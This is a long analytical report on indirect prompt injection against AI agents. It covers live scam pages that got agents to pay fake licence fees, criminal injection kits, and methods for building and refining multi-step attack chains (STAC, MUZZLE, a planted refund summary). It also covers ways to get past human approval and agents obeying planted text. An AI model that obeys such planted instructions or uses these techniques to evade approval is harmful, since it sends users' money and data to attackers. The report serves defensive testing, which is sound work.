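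Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in July 2026, describes the clearest examples of fraud aimed at agents. In one campaign, a site posed as the documentation for a Python library and used search-engine tricks to attract agents working on coding problems. Text outside the visible area of the page and in its metadata presented a $3 licence as the fix for an error. The site offered a card payment link and code for sending cryptocurrency, followed by a fake licence key. Zscaler traced ten code repositories, each linked to a similar site, to the same operator. In SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, Zscaler's Amit Banker suggested that the operator kept the sums low to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits.

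Zscaler tested 26 models in a sandbox, using an agent with browsing and payment tools and no spending limit. Four paid: two Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. No real money was at risk in the test, although Zscaler called its results "measurable real-world impact". The second campaign used a fake version of DeBank, a site for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with hidden text that presented it as the official site. No model accepted the fake site when also given the real one for comparison. Without that reference, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake site in one test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in another.

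Both campaigns used single payloads. The agent had to take several actions to complete the payment, and Zscaler calls the whole sequence an "attack chain", but the complete request was on one page and could have been checked there. The two companies were also partly counting the same operator's work, since the running-shoe site in Unit 42's examples is among the sites that Zscaler linked to the payment scam.

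Forcepoint found ten injection payloads on live sites. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Forcepoint nor Google saw sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. But Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains, which it took as a sign of organised tooling.

Criminals can now buy tools for indirect prompt injection. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* (July 2026) describes advertisements on closed forums for generators of malicious emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. The email tool hides white text on a white background. The calendar tool writes an invitation whose agenda tells an agent to upload data and then delete the instruction. One sample PDF has its command in a part of the file that an agent might never read, so the sellers are evidently still experimenting.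 *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, August 2026) brought the same research to wider attention. Each sample that Proofpoint shows contains its full request and doesn't rely on a second planted text.

These findings are weaker evidence against chains than they appear. Google's search began with stock phrases that tell a model to abandon its instructions, which a well-made piece of a chain does not contain. A search that examines one page at a time would also miss a request spread over several sites. The review by Brodt and colleagues lists a web page as the sole entry point for only three of its twenty-two attacks with four or more stages. Many of the others came through email, workplace messages, shared documents or code repositories, and a public web archive contains little private material of this sort.

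### Reported losses

The best-documented loss in the review is the Freysa case of November 2024, in which someone persuaded an AI agent to hand over about $47,000 in cryptocurrency. The attacker wrote to the agent directly, and the winning message was the 482nd attempt. Freysa was a public contest that invited people to try this, so it is not a typical victim.

Brodt and colleagues also mention AIXBT, a cryptocurrency agent that lost 55.5 ether in March 2025. They cite two news stories about it. One describes a scam on the agent, while the other's headline attributes the loss to unauthorised "dashboard access". If an intruder logged in to the agent's controls, the theft did not require prompt injection. The paper's entry on ChatGPT's search tool is also unclear. A note in the bibliography connects hidden text with a cryptocurrency theft, but the table lists only manipulated output and two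 stages.

The evidence of loss is even weaker for the campaigns on live websites. The cryptocurrency wallet in the payment scam Zscaler reported had received money, but in larger amounts than the site requested, so the payments may have come from earlier frauds. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes financial losses to the campaigns, but the entry is labeled "AI generated" and Zscaler's report does not support the claim. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which an attack like the military-glasses advertisement fooled a deployed ad reviewer.

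Some attacks may have gone unreported. An agent's owner may not notice a small, plausible charge such as a $3 fee, and a company that finds an injection has little reason to publish it. But the available cases do not show that chains are already causing widespread losses.

### What defenders should do first

Most teams should begin with single payloads, because these are the attacks criminals are known to plant and sell. They should test every place where an outsider can put text in front of the agent, including page metadata, invisible text, PDF attachments, calendar invitations that appear without being accepted, and image descriptions in advertisements. A team that tests only the visible text of web pages would miss most of the products in Proofpoint's list.

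Limits on the final action are also worth adding early, because they apply no matter how many texts the attacker plants. Banker advised SC Media's readers to restrict agents' access to payment methods and to require human approval for every financial transaction. An approval step would interrupt both the $3 licence scam and a five-step chain that ended in the same payment, if the person reads the request.

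Chains should be a higher priority for agents that have long-term memory, can read private data and can send messages without approval. Researchers have shown that attacks on such products work, and an attacker with one valuable target has more reason to do the extra work than one who plants payloads across the web. Criminals may have had no need for chains so far. Proofpoint speculates that they have been slow to attack AI systems because deceiving people still pays well. Similarly, as long as some agents obey a blunt request on one page, a chain adds work and more ways to fail. If better defences stop blunt requests, attackers will have more reason to use chains, and teams that have never tested one will have little idea how their agents respond.

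## How is a chain built for a security test?

To build a chain, a security team needs a goal, a sequence of tool calls that reaches it, a plausible reason for the agent to make each call, and places where an outsider could plant text. First versions often fail, so the team also needs a way to find out which part failed and revise it.

### What the tester has to prepare

The goal must be specific enough to check afterwards. "Misuse the calendar" is too vague, but "send the attendee list to an address outside the company" can be checked. In *Blocking at the Boundary*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) built chains of planted text to attack the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. They fixed each goal before the agent started, and accepted only goals that the user had not authorised and that the agent did not reach in an ordinary run. Teams still have to make most such choices themselves because,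 according to *ASPIRE* (2026), most automated methods work from goals, entry points or success checks that somebody has set in advance.

The tool calls in a chain have to work. A chatbot test can end when the model produces a certain text, but *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) points out that an attack on a tool-using agent succeeds only when the agent calls particular functions with the correct arguments. In a chain, each call also has to produce what the next one needs, such as a file, a search result or an address.

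In an indirect attack, the tester has to put the reason for each call somewhere the agent will read and an outsider could write. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition that used places such as comments, configuration files and descriptions of proposed code changes. The organisers chose one place for each of the 41 scenarios, so the contestants only had to write the text. Someone building a chain may have to choose several places and write texts that work together.

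*CoDeL* (2026) describes each attack with five fields: the target turn, the channel that carries the text, the method, the payload and the goal. A chain needs an entry like this for every planted text, and a record of which texts depend on others.

### The STAC pipeline

In *STAC* (first posted in September 2025), Li, He and colleagues at AWS AI Labs and UC Berkeley automated much of this work for attacks by a malicious user. Their method, Sequential Tool Attack Chaining, produces sequences of tool calls that look harmless one at a time but do damage together.

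In their example, the attacker wants to destroy an important document. The attacker first asks the agent to compress the document into a ZIP archive to save space, then to delete the original because the archive contains a copy, and finally to delete all ZIP files as clutter. The agent does all three, which destroys both copies of the document. Each request is something people ask for when they tidy their files.

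The pipeline has five roles, each played by a language model. The Generator receives a description of the environment, a list of the tools and a type of mistake for the agent to make, such as ignoring an unstated risk. It plans a chain of two to six tool calls, of which only the last is harmful. The Generator doesn't run any tools, so its plan may contain a wrong file name or a call that the environment doesn't allow.

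The Verifier catches such errors by running each call in the environment and comparing the result with the plan. If a call fails, the Verifier corrects the arguments, rearranges the chain or substitutes another tool. In the file example, suppose the compression tool saved its archive in a folder that the final deletion did not cover. The document would survive even though the plan seemed correct. Running the calls would reveal this before the tester tried to persuade the agent.

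For every verified call except the last, the Prompt Writer writes a user message that would naturally lead to that call. These messages, the calls and their recorded results form a conversation history, which the pipeline loads into the agent under test.

The Planner then reads the history and writes the agent a message intended to produce the final, harmful call. If the agent does not make the call, the Planner reads its reply and tries again, for up to three turns. The agent can make several tool calls within each turn. After each turn, the Judge scores how harmless the message looked, how much progress the attack made and how willing the agent was to help. The attack counts as a success only if it receives the highest score for progress.

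Li and colleagues present verification as a major advantage of STAC over MT-AgentRisk, a method that also spreads a harmful task over several turns but plans from the tools' documentation without running the tools. On simulated banking, travel and office tasks, STAC succeeded 95.1% of the time and MT-AgentRisk 53.2%. The comparison is not entirely fair, because MT-AgentRisk describes its steps in general terms. The researchers had to convert those steps into specific tool calls by matching words, and some of the resulting attacks called tools that did not exist. The result shows that a plan can do badly when it cannot be executed, but it doesn't isolate the contribution of verification.

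Li and colleagues tested only chains that had passed verification, so their success rates leave out attack ideas that never became executable. They do not report how many ideas failed in the main benchmark. In a later test with real tools, 90.3% of the candidate chains passed verification.

### What the 91.2% success rate measures

Li and colleagues built 483 cases and ran them against agents based on eight language models. The attacks succeeded in 91.2% of cases on average, with up to three turns allowed for the final call, and most attacks still worked when the researchers added defensive prompts. The success rate was above 90% for every model except Magistral-Small (77.8%), which sometimes wasn't capable enough to carry out the request.

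Of the 483 chains, 229 had two calls and 180 had three, so the high average is weak evidence about chains of five or six.

A more important limit is that the agent under test did not make the earlier calls. In a three-call case like the file example, it would start with a history in which it appeared to have compressed the document and deleted the original, and it would decide only whether to delete the ZIP files. The 91.2% is therefore the success rate of the last step, given that the earlier steps succeeded. If a live agent accepted each of two earlier requests 90% of the time, for example, the whole chain would succeed about 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.912).

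Li and colleagues argue that the invented history is a realistic part of the attack, because someone who has taken over an account could forge one, and some agent software accepts earlier message logs as context. That is true of some attackers, but a team that wants to know whether its agent would go along with a chain from the beginning has to run the whole conversation live. The researchers acknowledge that they did not do this.

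Li and colleagues also tested the Planner without the history, by having it put the same final goal in a single request. The success rate on the banking, travel and office tasks was 72.8%, compared with 95.1% for the full method. They attribute the difference to the history, but the full method had up to three attempts and the single request had only one, so some of the difference probably comes from the extra attempts.

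### Attackers who know less

In the main tests, the attacker knew which tools the agent had, what data was available and how everything was set up at the start. The attacker did not know the agent's system prompt or the model's internal parameters. A company testing its own product knows this much, but an outsider usually doesn't.

To see how much the knowledge matters, Li and colleagues ran the pipeline on a real file server and a real browser, connected through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of giving agents access to tools. This attacker saw only the descriptions of the tools and the task, so it had to make calls to discover which files existed. Against an agent based on GPT-4.1, the success rate fell to 35.5%.

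The agent refused in only 3.6% of cases, and 87.7% of the attacks made at least some progress. Li and colleagues conclude that many attacks failed because the attacker didn't know enough about the environment when building them. For example, a chain that depends on a missing file will fail even if the agent complies.

Differences besides the attacker's knowledge may explain part of the fall from 95.1% to 35.5%. The tasks were different, and the real tools had permission limits and could fail in ways that the simulated ones did not. Li and colleagues suggest that the lower figure approximates a lower bound for a realistic external attacker. A real outsider could do worse, because the attacker in the test could try out calls on the live tools while verifying its chains, and someone who can only edit a web page or send an email cannot.

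Planning still helped, but its true advantage may be smaller than the paper's main comparison implies. An attacker who improvised instead of using prepared chains succeeded on 12.5% of 32 tasks. The main text compares this with the 35.5% for prepared chains as if both figures came from the same tasks, but according to an appendix, the 35.5% comes from 139 scenarios. On a broader set of 356 tasks, the improvising attacker succeeded on 21.1%.

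### What changes when the attack comes from planted text

In STAC, the attacker is the user, and Li and colleagues leave indirect injection to future work. Their Planner can read the agent's reply and answer an objection. A tester who plants text cannot do this, because they have to write the text before the run. They also control only some of what the agent reads, and must predict which observations it will see and in what order.

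The order of the planted texts can matter as much as their wording. In an example from *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), one planted text has the agent serve files on the local machine, and another has it open that service to the public. If the agent reads the second text first, there may be no service to open. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues note in *ECLIPSE* (2026) that any deviation from the intended order can break such a chain.

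Liu and colleagues first recorded Claude Code and Codex completing tasks without any attack. A language model called the Designer read the complete record and proposed an attack goal, the text to plant, where to put it and the path the agent would probably take. After other checks removed unworkable designs, the researchers planted the text in a fresh copy of the environment and gave the agent the same task. Nobody changed the text or steered the agent during the run. If the attack failed, another model diagnosed the failure, and the Designer used the diagnosis to create a new design.

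One of their successful attacks targeted an agent that was reconciling a shop's refunds. Without the attack, the agent issued two authorised refunds and noted that a third order had already been refunded. In the attack, the researchers added a false summary to the response the agent received after the first refund, in which they claimed that the earlier payment on the third order had bounced and never reached the customer. The agent checked the order number, amount and recipient against the shop's genuine records, found that they matched, and paid the customer $3,612.59 a second time.

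The planted summary was false on only one point, so the genuine records helped the attack by confirming the other points when the agent checked them. The Designer could choose the false point because it had seen the ordinary run, in which the agent read the response to the first refund and later came to an order marked as already refunded.

This example also shows why testers should ask who could write in the chosen place. Anyone can comment on many public web pages, but adding a paragraph to a refund tool's response requires control over the data the tool returns, which few outsiders would have. Liu and colleagues deliberately give their attacker this ability, but a team that copies the design should check whether an attacker could have it in the team's own system.

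The planted text achieved its goal in 505 of 834 attempts on Claude Code (about 61%) and 765 of 1,236 on Codex (about 62%). Liu and colleagues warn against treating these raw yields as attack success rates, because the number of attempts varied and their scheduler favoured combinations of goal and entry point not yet covered. Still, the results show that careful prediction can make up for the lack of a conversation, at least when the tester has a complete record of the same agent doing the same task.

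Repetition can partly make up for not knowing what the agent will notice. When Lee and colleagues put the fragments of their divided instruction in separate tool outputs, they repeated each fragment three times and opened with a short text that encouraged the agent to remember related information. On average, the attack succeeded in 40.7% of tests with less filler text and 47.6% with more. Because they added the repetition and the opening text at the same time as they separated the fragments, these figures do not isolate the effect of separation.

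### Choosing where to plant the text

*MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026), an automated testing system for web agents, also begins with an ordinary run. It records each page the agent visits and each element it uses. A language model then ranks the places where an attacker could write, based on how likely the agent is to see each one, what access the attacker would need, and how much text would fit.

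MUZZLE next plants a meaningless placeholder in the best-ranked place and runs the task again. This shows whether the agent reads the placeholder and what surrounds it in the model's context. It also lets the tester try different payload wordings without rerunning the whole task each time. MUZZLE takes the model request in which the placeholder first appears, replaces the placeholder with a possible payload and sends only that request to the model. If the model's next action departs from the user's task, the payload is worth testing in a full run.

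A tester can easily plant the text in the wrong place. On a simulated forum, the system tried creating new posts, but other posts quickly buried them and the agent never saw the planted text. Replies to existing posts worked better. A tester who looked only at the final result might have concluded that the agent had resisted the attack.

When an attack uses several planted texts, the record of an ordinary run may not help the tester place all of them. In the budget-review example, a planted invitation points to a planted email. An agent on an ordinary run would have no reason to search the mailbox, so the record would help the tester place the invitation but not the email. To learn what the agent searches for and whether the planted email appears in the results, the tester has to plant the invitation and run the task again. Each additional text may need a similar run, because the agent reaches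 it only if the earlier ones have worked.

### Finding out why a chain failed

A failed chain is useful only if the tester can tell from the record where it stopped. MUZZLE separates two causes of failure that look the same from the outcome alone. If the planted text never entered the model's context, or the software cut it short, the system tries the next place on its list. If the model read the text but did not follow it, the system keeps the place and changes the wording. Without this distinction, a tester could keep rewriting text that the agent had never read.

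The agent may also take up the attacker's goal but fail to complete it. In the main MUZZLE tests, the GPT-4o-based agent took up the goal in 43 of 55 runs and completed it in 18. Sometimes it returned to the user's task partway through, particularly when the next action was clearly destructive. In other cases the work was too difficult. In a test on a code-hosting site, the attacker's goal was to set up an automatic notification that would leak information. The agent took up this goal in four of five runs but never completed it, which Syros and colleagues attribute to the long form it had to fill in.

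An attack fails if the agent cannot complete a required form, however persuasive the injected text is. MUZZLE reduces this risk by giving the agent the harmful goal as an ordinary task and recording the steps it takes. The payload can then include directions that suit the site. Like STAC's Verifier, this step shows which actions are necessary before the tester tries to disguise them.

Jiang and colleagues repair their task-injection chains one part at a time. If the agent doesn't make the intermediate call, such as a search, their system rewrites the text that was supposed to prompt it. If the agent makes that call but not the harmful one, the system rewrites only the later text. It stores successful attacks and uses them as examples for new cases with the same user task or the same goal. The method requires access to the agent's tool calls and intermediate reasoning.

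### Steps, tries and feedback

Such repairs matter because a chain can fail often even when each step usually works. For example, if a chain has five steps that each work 80% of the time, the chance that all five work in one run is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. This assumes that every step and every try is independent.

Now suppose the attacker can try each step up to three times before moving on. A step fails only if all three tries fail, which happens 0.8% of the time (0.2³). Each step therefore succeeds 99.2% of the time, and all five succeed about 96% of the time (0.992⁵).

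| What the attacker can do | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Run the chain once, with steps that work 80% of the time | 33% |
| Run it once, with better text that raises each step to 90% | 59% |
| Run the whole chain up to three times, with steps at 80% | 70% |
| Try each step up to three times, with steps at 80% | 96% |

Halving the failure rate of every step would take a lot of skill, but it would raise the chance of success less than running the original chain two more times. Retrying individual steps helps most, because a failure at the fourth step does not waste the three that worked. Without these retries, the attacker would need about eight complete runs to have the same chance of success.

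A malicious user can retry a step during the conversation, as STAC's Planner does, but an attacker who plants text normally cannot, because the text is fixed once the run begins. A tester can partly make up for this by rehearsing, for example by trying several wordings on the one request in which the agent would read them. The finished chain must still work from beginning to end in a single run, so rehearsal helps only if the chosen wording works reliably.

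In the STAC results, successive turns were far from independent. Across the eight models, the final call succeeded in 80.0% of cases after one turn, 88.9% after two and 91.2% after three. If the turns had been independent, the rate would have reached 96% after two and more than 99% after three. The second turn succeeded in only about 45% of the remaining cases, and the third in about 21%, because the easier cases had already succeeded. In a small pilot with up to ten turns, Li and colleagues found almost no further gain after the third.

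Repeating an attack therefore has limited value if it fails the same way each time. Feedback helps the attacker change the part that failed. Syros and colleagues ran payloads from MUZZLE ten times on each of three sites. The payloads succeeded 86.7% of the time, compared with 20% for fixed templates from an earlier benchmark. This comparison overstates MUZZLE's advantage because the researchers chose goals for which MUZZLE had already found a working attack. But the result shows that text refined through feedback can work repeatedly without further changes.

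Jiang and colleagues found that allowing more attack turns against GPT-4o and Qwen-3 raised the success rate more steeply than allowing more rounds of text optimisation. An extra turn can give the attacker both another chance to influence the agent and another piece of the chain, so the result does not separate the effect of retries from that of a longer chain. It does suggest that repeatedly rewriting the same text has diminishing returns.

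The evidence suggests that a tester should put more effort into repeated runs and good records than into a clever first draft. Security teams can do both when testing their own agents. For example, OpenAI's automated attacker can try an injection in a simulator that, according to CyberScoop, returns the target agent's full reasoning and actions.

An outside attacker often has neither the retries nor the feedback. Someone attacking a widely available product can rehearse on a private copy, and both Liu and colleagues and Syros and colleagues assume attackers will do this. But the copy does not contain the victim's emails, files or saved memories. A public web page may reach many agents, which gives the attacker more tries, but the attacker may still learn only that a few worked. If nothing comes back, the attacker cannot tell whether the agent never opened the page, read it and ignored it,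 or stopped one call before completing the chain.

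## Do security teams have the skills, tools and access this takes?

Most security teams probably lack the skills, tools and access to build and test these chains, but the evidence is indirect. Security staff answered several surveys about AI in 2025 and 2026, but none of those described below covered whether a team could build and run a chain. The documentation of common testing tools is more informative. It shows that the tools can hold a long conversation with a model but offer little help with planted texts that depend on one another. Automation has made payloads much easier to write and revise, but a tester still needs a realistic copy of the agent, a record of each step, and permission to plant text in the services the agent reads.

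### What the surveys measured

Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. NeuralTrust's *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026) is the survey that comes closest to measuring how many organisations red team their agents. NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, questioned 164 security and data leaders in August and September 2025. Only 19% had red teaming in place for agents.

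That does not mean that four in five companies leave live agents untested. Of the same respondents, 46% had not started to adopt agents and 40% were still running pilots. Only 14% had agents in production or were scaling them across departments, so more respondents reported red teaming than reported agents in full use. (The report's summary nevertheless gives 72% as the share that have implemented or are scaling agents.)

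Pentera's *AI Security Exposure Benchmark 2026* (2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 300 senior security executives at US companies with at least 3,000 employees. Pentera, which sells automated security testing, commissioned the survey. When asked to choose their two biggest barriers to securing AI, half the executives chose a lack of internal expertise, 30% chose unclear testing methods and 17% chose budget. Because nobody could pick more than two, these figures show which barriers the executives thought most important, not how many teams lack expertise, clear testing methods or money.

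Pentest-Tools.com's *AI pentesting in 2026* (2026) surveyed 158 security testers. Of these, 25.9% regularly tested AI systems and 49.4% did so only when a client or colleague asked. The published results don't describe what the tests covered, so they presumably could include tests that only sent a few hostile messages to a chatbot. All of the respondents already used AI-assisted security tools, so they are probably more comfortable with AI than the average tester.

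Cobalt, which sells penetration tests (simulated attacks on a customer's systems), surveyed about 450 security professionals. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%, New Study Finds*, 60% said they needed stronger capabilities for testing language models, but only 42% planned to increase human-led red teaming. Cobalt also reported that the share who felt able to keep up with the security implications of AI fell from 64% to 51%.

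All four sponsors sell testing or protection, so they benefit if customers feel unprepared. Still, the answers are consistent with each other, and testing a chain requires everything a simpler test of an agent does, plus more. Teams able to test chains are therefore probably a minority. Nobody has measured how small that minority is, and any percentage given for it comes from a survey question about something else.

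### What a chain test requires

Testers first need a copy of the agent, with its tools and data, that they can reset after each run. The early steps of a chain often leave something behind, such as a saved memory or a new file, that can change the result of the next run. The data must also be realistic. In a test mailbox with six emails, the agent will easily find the planted one, but in a real mailbox its search may never return it. Microsoft recommends a "purple environment", a system outside production with resources like those in production.

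The tester also needs a log of every tool call and observation. A chat transcript contains only the messages between the user and the agent, so it may not show where a chain stopped.

Security teams need some expertise in language models even if a model writes the payloads. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, the ETH Zurich study mentioned earlier, tested a method called Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). In TAP, an attacking model writes several payloads, a second model scores the target's responses, and the attacking model revises the most promising attempts. The choice of attacking model made a large difference. Replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 as the attacking model raised the success rate of payloads meant to work across many user tasks from 0.4% to 4.7% against an agent based on GPT-5.

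Models used as attackers can also refuse the task. With GPT-5-mini, refusals initially spoiled about 47% of outcomes. Sometimes the model wrote a payload that warned the target it was reading a malicious injection. The researchers cut the share of spoiled outcomes to about 23% by presenting the work as a defensive assessment and giving low scores to payloads that the target refused. A team without this experience could easily conclude that its agent had resisted an attack when the attacking model had refused to produce one.

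Security teams also need to be able to run many queries. One TAP search for a single combination of user task and attack goal took about 0.6 hours on average. The experiment included four searches for each of 80 combinations, which would take about 192 hours if run one after another. Chains make the search larger, since three planted texts with ten possible wordings each give 1,000 versions. Testing one text at a time reduces this to 30 trials, but only if the tester can restart the agent from the point where it reads each text. It also assumes that the best wording for one text does not depend on the others.

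Teams do not seem to need access to the model's internal parameters. The ETH Zurich researchers compared TAP, which only sends queries and reads the responses, with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses the model's internal calculations to choose which tokens to change. Against the small open model Qwen3-4B, TAP succeeded 44.6% of the time and GCG 23.0%. A version of GCG that chose its changes at random did about as well as the original. A company whose agent runs on a hosted model is therefore at little disadvantage in testing it, even though it cannot see the parameters.

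Finally, the tester needs permission to plant content in connected services, which can be as much an organisational problem as a technical one. An agent may read the company's mail, calendar, shared documents and customer records, each with a different administrator. In Pentera's survey, 56% of the executives said several teams shared responsibility for AI security, and only 20% gave it to the security team alone. Planting text in live services also risks exposing other people's agents to it. Teams also cannot test agents they do not know about, and 66% of the same executives had limited visibility into the AI systems their companies were using.

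### What the common tools support

Many testing products now advertise "multi-turn" attacks, usually meaning that the tool simulates a hostile user in a conversation. A tool that does this well may still be unable to test a chain of planted texts.

Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent shows how quickly the tools have changed and what they still lack. It automates attacks using PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source red-teaming framework. In July 2025, Microsoft's *Run AI Red Teaming Agent locally (preview)* said that it supported only single-turn text interactions. It tested for four kinds of content (violence, hate and unfairness, sexual content, and self-harm) but did not test an agent's actions.

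Microsoft (2025) announced tests for agents in November, including one for indirect prompt injection. This test pairs an ordinary user request with a synthetic email or document that contains a placeholder. It then replaces the placeholder with an attack and returns the text to the agent through a mock tool. An evaluator checks whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as leaking personal data. The sample code sets the number of turns to five.

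In December 2025, the documentation listed multi-turn attacks and Crescendo, the gradual conversational method described earlier, alongside indirect injection. It described no way to make one planted text depend on another. The tests for data leakage and prohibited actions were still single-turn and in English only. More importantly, the mock tools could return synthetic data but could not imitate behaviour. If an agent creates a file at one step and shares it at the next, the second tool has to respond as if the file exists. Microsoft acknowledged that the product lacked a fully locked-down sandbox and said it restrained the attacks to avoid real-world effects.

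The product also supported only agents hosted on Microsoft's own Foundry platform that used Azure tools. It did not support Foundry's workflow agents, browser automation or calls to connected agents. The last two gaps matter because the attacks in earlier sections often began with a web page or spread from one agent to another.

Teams can use PyRIT directly, but they have to do more of the work themselves. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), a joint project with the AI Exchange at OWASP, a security organisation, rated PyRIT's support for multi-turn conversation as full and ready for production. PyRIT can adapt each message to the target's last reply, record the whole exchange and score it. It evaluates the model's text but cannot observe which tools the agent called or track the agent's internal state, so teams have to connect it to the agent's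 logs.

The evaluation's example of a memory-poisoning test sends the model a series of messages, each falsely reminding it of some earlier permission, and checks whether it refuses. This is useful for testing whether a model believes a lying user, but it doesn't test whether text in an email can enter an assistant's memory and cause harm in another session, as the attacks described earlier did. The Cloud Security Alliance also found that PyRIT is hard to learn and needs an expert to set the goals, choose the attacking model and interpret the results.

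Palo Alto Networks uses "multi-turn" in the same conversational sense. Its *Multi-turn Attack Support* explains how the company's red-teaming product keeps a conversation going, either by resending the full history with each message or by using a session identifier. The company suggests using this to test whether someone could poison an agent's memory, but the attack arrives through the conversation.

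| Tool and date | Multi-turn conversation | Multi-step indirect injection |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent, July 2025 | No | No |
| The same product, December 2025 | Yes | Planted text in mock tool results, with no documented way to link several texts |
| PyRIT, June 2026 | Yes | Needs custom integration to observe tool calls and state |
| Palo Alto Networks' multi-turn feature, February 2026 | Yes | Not part of the feature |

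Research systems do better. AgentLAB plants texts that depend on one another, and MUZZLE finds places for them on working websites. A capable team can borrow these designs but has to adapt them to its own agent. The Microsoft documentation dates from December 2025 and the market changes fast, so buyers should ask suppliers for a demonstration. A good one would plant two texts in different services, where the agent finds the second only by following the first.

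### A year of attacks by Microsoft's red team

Microsoft's AI Red Team attacked deployed agents for twelve months and summarised the results in June 2026 in *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*. Several of these engagements produced complete chains from an outside input to a serious result, such as stolen data, with no human action after the agent started. The team often combined indirect injection with memory poisoning. One successful injection was enough to plant a memory that affected later sessions.

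The team exploited human approval more consistently than any other weakness. Some attacks wore reviewers down with repeated requests. Others split the work into steps that did not seem to need review individually, although their combined effect did. The team also introduced misleading data early in a session to influence the agent's later reasoning. Most of the systems lacked the whole-session analysis needed to detect this.

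According to Microsoft, testing the model alone will not reveal several of these failures, so testers have to run multi-step attacks against the complete system, from the start of a task to the end. The tool documentation also suggests that products that send messages to a model and score its replies don't test the parts of the system where these chains worked.

Microsoft does not give the number of engagements, systems or attempts, and describes frequency only in words such as "high". The account shows that a skilled team can build working chains against real products, but not how much effort each chain took or how many attempts failed. It is also weak evidence about other companies' teams, because few companies have a dedicated AI red team or a year to spend on the work.

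Knowing the system from the inside is less of an advantage when the agent readily describes its own tools. Many of the most damaging attacks depended on details such as the names of those tools or the conditions that trigger human approval, and the team could often get these by asking the agent. In the STAC tests, attacks succeeded much less often when the attacker knew less about the environment.

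### One tester with a coding agent

In June 2026, *Building an Indirect Prompt Injection Workflow* (Guy, 2026) described what one tester at the security company SpecterOps could do with automation. Guy built an agent that could search a Notion knowledge base, run commands and fetch web pages. He aimed to plant text in one Notion page that would make the agent collect information and send it to an outside server. The agent ran first on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and later on Sonnet 4.6.

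Each attempt took two to three minutes by hand, because Guy had to edit the page, run the agent, read the response and clean up. The same payload could work once and then fail repeatedly, so Guy could learn little from a single failure. After several hours, Guy could get the agent to repeat and encode text, but attempts to make it run commands or contact a server mostly failed.

Guy then had OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, automate writing, planting, testing and revising payloads. The workflow started with an easy goal and moved to a harder one after enough payloads had worked. In one representative run against Sonnet 4.5, it tested 440 payloads in two to three hours and reached its final goal of sending encoded data to the server. At Guy's manual pace, testing that many would have taken 15 to 22 hours of continuous work.

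The workflow tested payloads in batches of 40, and six of the eleven batches went on a single stage, getting the agent to contact the server at all. Once that worked, adding the data took only one more batch. Automation was most useful for getting the agent to make contact, where a person would probably have given up or changed the goal.

The payloads that worked on Sonnet 4.5 failed on Sonnet 4.6, which identified the attack and warned the user. Guy restarted the workflow with the old payloads as examples, and after several rounds it produced new ones that succeeded 90% and 100% of the time. Guy doesn't say how many trials those percentages are based on. An attack that works on one model version may therefore fail on the next, but the newer model may still be vulnerable to a revised attack.

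The setting favoured the attacker. Guy owned both the agent and the Notion page, gave the agent powerful tools, and asked it the same question each time so that it would always read the planted text. The two to three hours exclude the time spent building the workflow. Although the agent took several actions, the attack was a single payload on one page, so the workflow never had to coordinate texts in different places.

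The public version of the model that wrote the payloads refused so often that Guy switched to a less restricted version, available through OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme. A team that copies the method without such access may find that its automation stalls. The storage format also affected the results, as one payload worked when Notion stored it as several blocks of text but failed as one large block. A test with a mock tool that returns the same words as plain text could therefore give a different result from a test on the real service.

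Guy thought a more experienced tester could have found a working payload faster by hand. That is plausible for a single payload against one model, but automation lets the tester repeat the process whenever the model changes.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI has automated red teaming on a much larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) started from GPT-5.5 and trained a model to find prompt injections and jailbreaks. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, with about as much computing power as OpenAI used for reinforcement learning in its recent production models. They call it the largest documented safety training run.

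GPT-Red, the attacking model, trains through self-play against several defending models that are learning at the same time. At the start of each round, the system picks a task for the defender, where the attack will go and a goal, such as leaking a password. GPT-Red writes an attack to a file and tries it on the defender with a special tool. It can read the result, edit the file and try again. When it submits a final version, automatic checks reject the attack if it breaks the rules. Otherwise, the system inserts it into the defender's run and lets the run continue. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the user's task.

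Using many defenders kept the attacks varied. In early trials with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks. Being able to revise its attacks also helped a model that had not gone through this training. In a test on conflicts between developer and user instructions, it succeeded more often when it could learn from each attempt than when it made the same number of independent attempts.

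GPT-Red has more information than most outsiders. It usually gets the user's latest message and the original content at the spot where its attack will go. After a trial, it sometimes also gets the defender's entire run and the probabilities the defender assigned to each token. But it cannot choose where to attack, and in an indirect attack it can change only one tool response or a set of files without special authority, such as downloaded market reports.

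This restriction makes GPT-Red a poor guide to chains. An attack confined to one tool response cannot put a pointer in a calendar and a second text in a mailbox. An attacker could in principle split a request across the files, but Wallace and colleagues do not report a separate result for such attacks. GPT-Red can hold conversations over several turns in some settings, but there it plays a user rather than someone who plants text.

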